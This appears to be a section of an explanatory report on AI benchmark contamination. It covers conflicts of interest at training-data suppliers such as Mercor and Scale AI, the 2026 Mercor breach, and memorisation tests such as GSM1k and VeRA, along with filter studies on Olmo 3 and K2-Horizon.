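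Scale AI helped build Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index. Its *New Frontier of AI*, a summary of a conference talk, begins with models' poor results on some of the company's benchmarks and ends by recommending realistic training environments, such as its own Scale Gymnasium. The poor results may be accurate, but they also help Scale AI sell Scale Gymnasium.

People also move between the two kinds of work. On 18 November 2026, Foody announced that Jason Wei, first author of the BrowseComp paper, was joining Mercor, according to 机器之心's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). Wei had spent about a year at Meta and will be Mercor's chief scientist, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor* reports. He said data would shape the future as more companies train their own models.

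### When training follows the test

A developer can train for a benchmark without copying its questions. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that "people take inspiration from the evals", often inadvertently. He said researchers want a new model to score well at its release, so they look for reinforcement learning that would help with those tests. He thought that this, combined with models' limited ability to generalise, could explain why they do better on benchmarks than in everyday use.

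Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation and gave no measurements, but the practice is documented for the model K2-Horizon. Its developers turned data from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, into training tasks with the same file layout and submission method as MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions. They then used MLE-bench to compare versions of the model. They also based a set of questions about long documents on the design of another benchmark.

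Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's can be sensible, because if the benchmark represents useful work, practising similar work should make the model more useful. But the score misleads readers who take it as evidence of ability on unfamiliar work. Decontamination, which removes copied benchmark questions from training data, doesn't solve this, because the new tasks may not contain any.

The problem is worse when a supplier sells training tasks and also runs a benchmark. If Mercor used the accounting program in the earlier example for both a private benchmark and a set of training tasks, a developer that bought the tasks could teach its model where the program stores refunds and how Mercor's experts like a spreadsheet laid out. That model would then have an advantage on the benchmark over an equally capable model trained without the tasks, even though neither developer had seen a test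 question. In the SWE-smith experiment, practice on SymPy helped with later SymPy bugs, which hints that such familiarity matters, but the test was small.

The supplier also decides which weaknesses the benchmark measures, and may favour those for which it has data to sell. Mercor also ranks its own customers' models. Dina lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also seeking business from Chinese developers. There is little public evidence of favouritism in the scores. For instance, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 leads the APEX-1 ranking, although Meta suspended its work with Mercor in April 2026.

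The overlap also has advantages. Suppliers already employ the experts, and checks such as blind solving and searching for shortcuts improve both tests and training tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that the best task builders are probably those who create benchmarks that people use. A public benchmark also lets outsiders inspect a supplier's work, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro, whereas training tasks usually stay private. However, the benchmark may not be typical of the supplier's other work. Each FrontierCode benchmark task took more than 40 hours of work, far more than a price of a few hundred dollars could cover.

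These scores would be easier to interpret if the supplier disclosed which developers had bought tasks built with the same applications or by the same authors as its benchmark. The supplier could also have an outside evaluator write a second test of the same skills. If a customer's model led on the supplier's test but not on the second one, familiarity with the supplier's tasks would be a likely reason.

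### The people who write the tasks

Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor recruit specialists for $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, $133 covers 80 minutes of work, so many contractors must work short days or earn much less.

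Work can also stop without warning. 新智元 describes Katya, a writer who had lost work to AI and asked for a pseudonym. Before starting at Mercor, she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing requests for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging them. Each task took hours. Managers didn't name the customer or explain the project's purpose. Katya liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

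Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This is one person's account, but other reporting also describes insecure work. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins reports that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates.

These conditions may affect the tasks as well as the people who write them. An author who doesn't know what a task is for can't easily judge which mistakes the grader should catch. An author who expects the project to end at any moment has little reason to spend extra time looking for loopholes. No study in this area has measured how much pay or job security affects task quality.

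### The breach at Mercor

Monitoring software helps a supplier check that contractors do their own work, but it also creates a store of sensitive data. In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says an intruder used the code to enter some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. Mercor offered affected contractors two years of free credit monitoring.

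Workers sued Mercor over both the collection and the exposure of their data, according to Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (*The Wall Street Journal*, 2026). The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and says the exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The workers allege that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws.

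It is less clear what the intruder learned about AI developers. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Nolan also mentions reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects, but these were unconfirmed in early April. Mercor's notice to contractors covers only personal information.

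Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A supplier to several developers may hold tasks, graders and answers that each developer wants to keep from the others, so one breach can expose all of that material. If the same systems hold a private benchmark, a thief could take its answers too. Some developers are already building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

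## GSM1k and VeRA: rewriting a test to detect memorisation

Test questions can reach a model's training data through theft, a web page or a purchased set of practice tasks. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data, but they can test for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. The scores should be about equal if the model relies on skill, and lower on the new questions if it remembers answers.

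The experiment is more sensitive when the questions are hard. Suppose a model can work out a share s of the questions and remembers the answers to a share m of the rest. It scores s + (1 − s) × m on the old questions and s on the new ones, so

drop = (1 − s) × m

If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the original questions, its score drops by 12 points on the rewritten test when it can work out 60% of the questions, but by only 1.5 points when it can work out 95%.

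### GSM1k: new school problems

Scale AI ran this experiment in 2024 on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new set, GSM1k, which people wrote without help from AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote another with the same number. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. This check left 1,419 of 2,108 problems. After a further review, the team dropped more problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

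The team then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

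Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models' scores may have held steady because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems without having memorised them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also supports this explanation, since memory adds little to the score of a model that can already solve almost all the problems. For the same reason, the result doesn't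 show that the leading models had never seen GSM8K.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, although it didn't assign the test text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

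### VeRA: one problem turned into a program

People can write new school problems fairly quickly, but competition problems take experts much longer. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each problem into a small program that can produce any number of new versions with their answers.

One example comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The circle through the corners of triangle ABC has centre O and radius R = 13. The circle that touches all three sides of the triangle from inside has centre I and radius r = 6. The lines IA and OI are perpendicular, and the task is to find AB × AC.

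Two standard facts about triangles are that OI² = R² − 2Rr and that AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr. Because of the right angle, and because OA is also a radius of the outer circle, Pythagoras gives

IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr

and therefore AB × AC = 2Rr + 4Rr = 6Rr. With the original numbers, the answer is 6 × 13 × 6 = 468.

The language model writes three things:

- a template, which is the text of the problem with blanks for R and r;
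- a generator, which picks new values, such as R = 14 and r = 5;
- an answer program, which checks the values and calculates 6Rr, here 420.

The answer program has to reject impossible values such as R = 10 and r = 6, since R is at least twice r in every triangle. It must also return 468 for the original numbers, which guards against a wrong formula. Another model call then checks the wording of each new question. If a check fails, the language model revises its work, with up to 20 attempts per problem.

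Each AIME problem cost about $11 to convert, and further versions cost almost nothing. Experts solved 209 of the new competition problems without seeing the code and accepted all 209.

The method detects memorised answers better than memorised solutions. A model that has memorised "468" will fail the new version, but one that has memorised the formula 6Rr from a published solution will pass, even if it could not have derived the formula.

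### Why only the AIME scores fell

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 leading models, most of them from 2025, with five attempts per question. The table gives their average scores.

| Source of the problems | Original | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

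All 16 models did worse on the new AIME 2024 problems. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, and GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth place to twelfth. If memory caused the whole drop, the formula implies that the models remembered the answers to almost half of the problems they couldn't work out.

Cheng and colleagues use the other sets as controls. If the conversion had introduced wrong answers or confusing wording, scores should have fallen on those sets too. GSM8K is widely copied but easy, while Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. Scores fell only on problems that were both hard and widely copied. The drop was also twice as large for the 2024 contest as for the 2025 one, which had been online for a shorter time. This pattern held when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs instead of GPT-5.

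Beyond-AIME is the more useful control, because memorisation could have raised models' scores a lot there but only a little on GSM8K. The conversion also seems to have removed some faulty GSM8K questions, which could hide a small effect of memorisation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 2.1% of the original questions but only 0.8% of the new ones.

The new numbers may also make some AIME problems harder. One original problem asks about colouring the corners of an octagon, and the new version has 12 corners. Gemini 3 Pro handled the cases it would have needed for the octagon but went wrong on the extra ones. It may have been following a remembered solution, but the new version also has more cases to work through. A drop of 14 points on 30 problems amounts to about four problems, so a few that became much harder could account for a good part of it. The published margin of error, about three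 points either way, reflects differences between models and not the choice of problems.

Timing people on both versions, as Scale AI did for GSM1k, would show how much harder the new problems are. Another test, proposed by Cheng and colleagues, is to convert a contest held after every model's training data ended. If familiarity with the original problems explains the drop in scores, converting that contest should not lower them.

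### Harder versions and training problems

The same method can make a problem harder, for example by changing the triangle's right angle to 60°. On 14 problems from AIME 2024, selecting the hardest of up to five such versions lowered the average score from 84.9% to 58.6%. These versions need more checking, because there is no known answer to compare with the program's. Experts accepted 75% at first and 95% after repairs. On AMO-Bench, a set of very hard olympiad problems, the modified versions were easier than the originals. The answer has to be something a program can calculate, which rules out many of the hardest ideas.

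Since the program supplies both questions and answers, a developer can also use it to produce training problems. Cheng and colleagues recommend documenting this and holding some problems back. If the developer trains on some triangles and tests on others from the same program, the score measures how well the model applies a familiar method to new numbers. To test the model on unfamiliar methods, the developer has to keep whole programs out of training.

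### Degrees of contamination

Training data can give away a test question to different degrees. The table uses the triangle problem as an example.

| In the training data | Does matching words find it? | Do new numbers expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the problem with its answer | Yes | Yes, if the model learned only the answer |
| A paraphrase or a Spanish translation | Seldom | Yes, if the model learned only the answer |
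| A forum post explaining why the answer is 6Rr | Only if it quotes the problem | No |
| Thousands of other triangle problems | No | No |

The fixes that models recalled in SWE-bench came from public software projects, not from copies of the benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also counts repeated testing on the same hidden questions, which was a problem in the early ARC competitions.

Most filters look for word sequences that a test question and a training document share. Take this invented question:

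"A baker makes 12 trays of rolls each morning and sells 9 of them before noon. How many trays are left?"

It has 21 words and therefore 14 overlapping sequences of eight words. If someone copies the question but changes "morning" to "day", eight of those sequences no longer match, but six still do, so the filter finds the copy. Now consider a paraphrase:

"Of the dozen trays of rolls that a bakery turns out at dawn, nine are gone by midday. What remains?"

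The longest sequence of words the two questions share is "trays of rolls". A filter for three-word matches would find it but would also flag many harmless recipes.

### How much the filters miss

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for paraphrases of test questions. They converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, found the closest matches to each test question, and had a language model judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. They examined only 1% of the data from the first stage of training, but all of it from later stages.

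They found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a set from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They then ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates. GPT-4's filter, which looks for 50 identical characters, removed the most, with 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. The filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%.

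The definition of a duplicate was broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its match in the training data is another programmer's function that does the same. Programmers often write such functions, so many of the duplicates were probably written independently of the benchmark.

Exact copies of test questions can also get into training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although the model's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores. They have since corrected the error.

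### What training on paraphrases does

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting MuSR, a set of 250 long reasoning puzzles, into halves. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original puzzles from both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, roughly as much as after training on exact copies. Training on similar texts that did not duplicate the puzzles made almost no difference.

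The model had seen no version of the other half, so it can't have remembered those answers and must have learned something about how to solve this type of puzzle. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues take this as evidence that the learning was narrow, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles both before and after.

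Results on other benchmarks varied. An earlier version of *soft contamination* reports that training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles raised the score little or not at all. Training on rewritten exercises from half of MBPP raised accuracy by about nine points on that half and seven on the other. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55% to 67%, so in this case the gain was not limited to MBPP.

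The researchers also tried a smaller amount, mixing 500 rewritten MuSR puzzles into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Compared with clean training, this raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in three models. They based the ratio on how often they had found duplicates of MBPP exercises. This ratio is probably too high for most benchmarks, because MBPP's tasks are so common, and a search for MuSR puzzles in the Olmo 3 data found none.

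### What developers do, and what outsiders can't check

*K2-Horizon* describes how one developer filters test questions out of its training data. A program looks for any sequence of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that a training document shares with a test question, then extends the match as far as it can. Rare sequences add more to the match score than common ones, and short questions require a closer match. If the score reaches 0.85 out of 1, the team deletes the whole document.

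The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This removed 88,625 documents, most of them because they contained questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU or its successor, MMLU-Pro. The team acknowledges that the filter can't find paraphrases or translations. Exact copies that the team found but left in may also affect the model's scores on the other 190 benchmarks.

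A smaller training set allows a more thorough search for overlap with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. K2-Horizon's first training stage, by contrast, used up to 22 trillion tokens. Because the comparison leaves out the reference answers, it could miss a task that gives away an answer without resembling the question.

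Developers and benchmark builders also use other protections, each with a weakness:

- A canary string works only if the developer searches for it and the copy still contains it. Someone who quotes a question on a blog will usually leave it out.
- Even private questions reach a company's servers when builders test its model. Scale AI therefore also kept back a few GSM1k problems that it sent to no one, so that it could later check for leaks.
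- LiveCodeBench and LiveBench regularly add new questions, as SWE-rebench does with coding tasks. But each batch protects the test only until developers train newer models, and one batch may be harder than another.

Outsiders can't repeat the checks behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's memorisation warnings on SWE-Bench Pro, because they don't have the training data or a full record of how the developer used the benchmark. Lambert points out that no developer says which public benchmarks it kept for a final test and which it used to guide training. Developers themselves may not know that their training data contains test questions, since several popular public training sets include some, including one that overlaps with the MATH benchmark.

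Developers who publish their data are the easiest to criticise. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic copies only because Olmo 3's data was public. The earlier version of their paper warns against assuming that Olmo is worse than closed models.

### Is practice contamination?

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied how practice on a test's type of task affects scores, using 56 models that had not yet been fine-tuned. With equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests.

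A further experiment suggests that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill with the lettered multiple-choice format. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking which of four endings best fits a description. Usually, a program compares how likely the model considers each ending, and newer models led by only about one point. When the researchers labelled the endings A to D and had the models choose a letter, the lead grew to 11 points. Memorised HellaSwag answers should have helped in both forms, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the increase.

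Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such practice cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the method, and it became common. The researchers would give every model the same practice before comparing scores. Outsiders can do this with models that anyone can download and train, but not with most leading commercial models.

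Lambert also argues that the training questions published with GSM8K and MATH were good data, so it was rational for a developer to use them if it didn't rely on those benchmarks to track progress.

Spiesberger and colleagues object that practice may raise a score without improving general reasoning, a point also raised in the dispute over generated ARC puzzles. In the earlier version of their paper, they consider the reply that developers may want to train a model on every common task, so that users seldom need anything unfamiliar to it. They accept this as a legitimate goal but want developers to state it openly, because a model trained that way may still fail on a new type of problem.

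The objection matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Many programmers need to flatten a nested list, so a model that learned to do it from ordinary code has learned something useful, even though MBPP tests the same thing. Few people need help with a MuSR puzzle, so practice on those puzzles is useful only if it improves the model's reasoning on other tasks.
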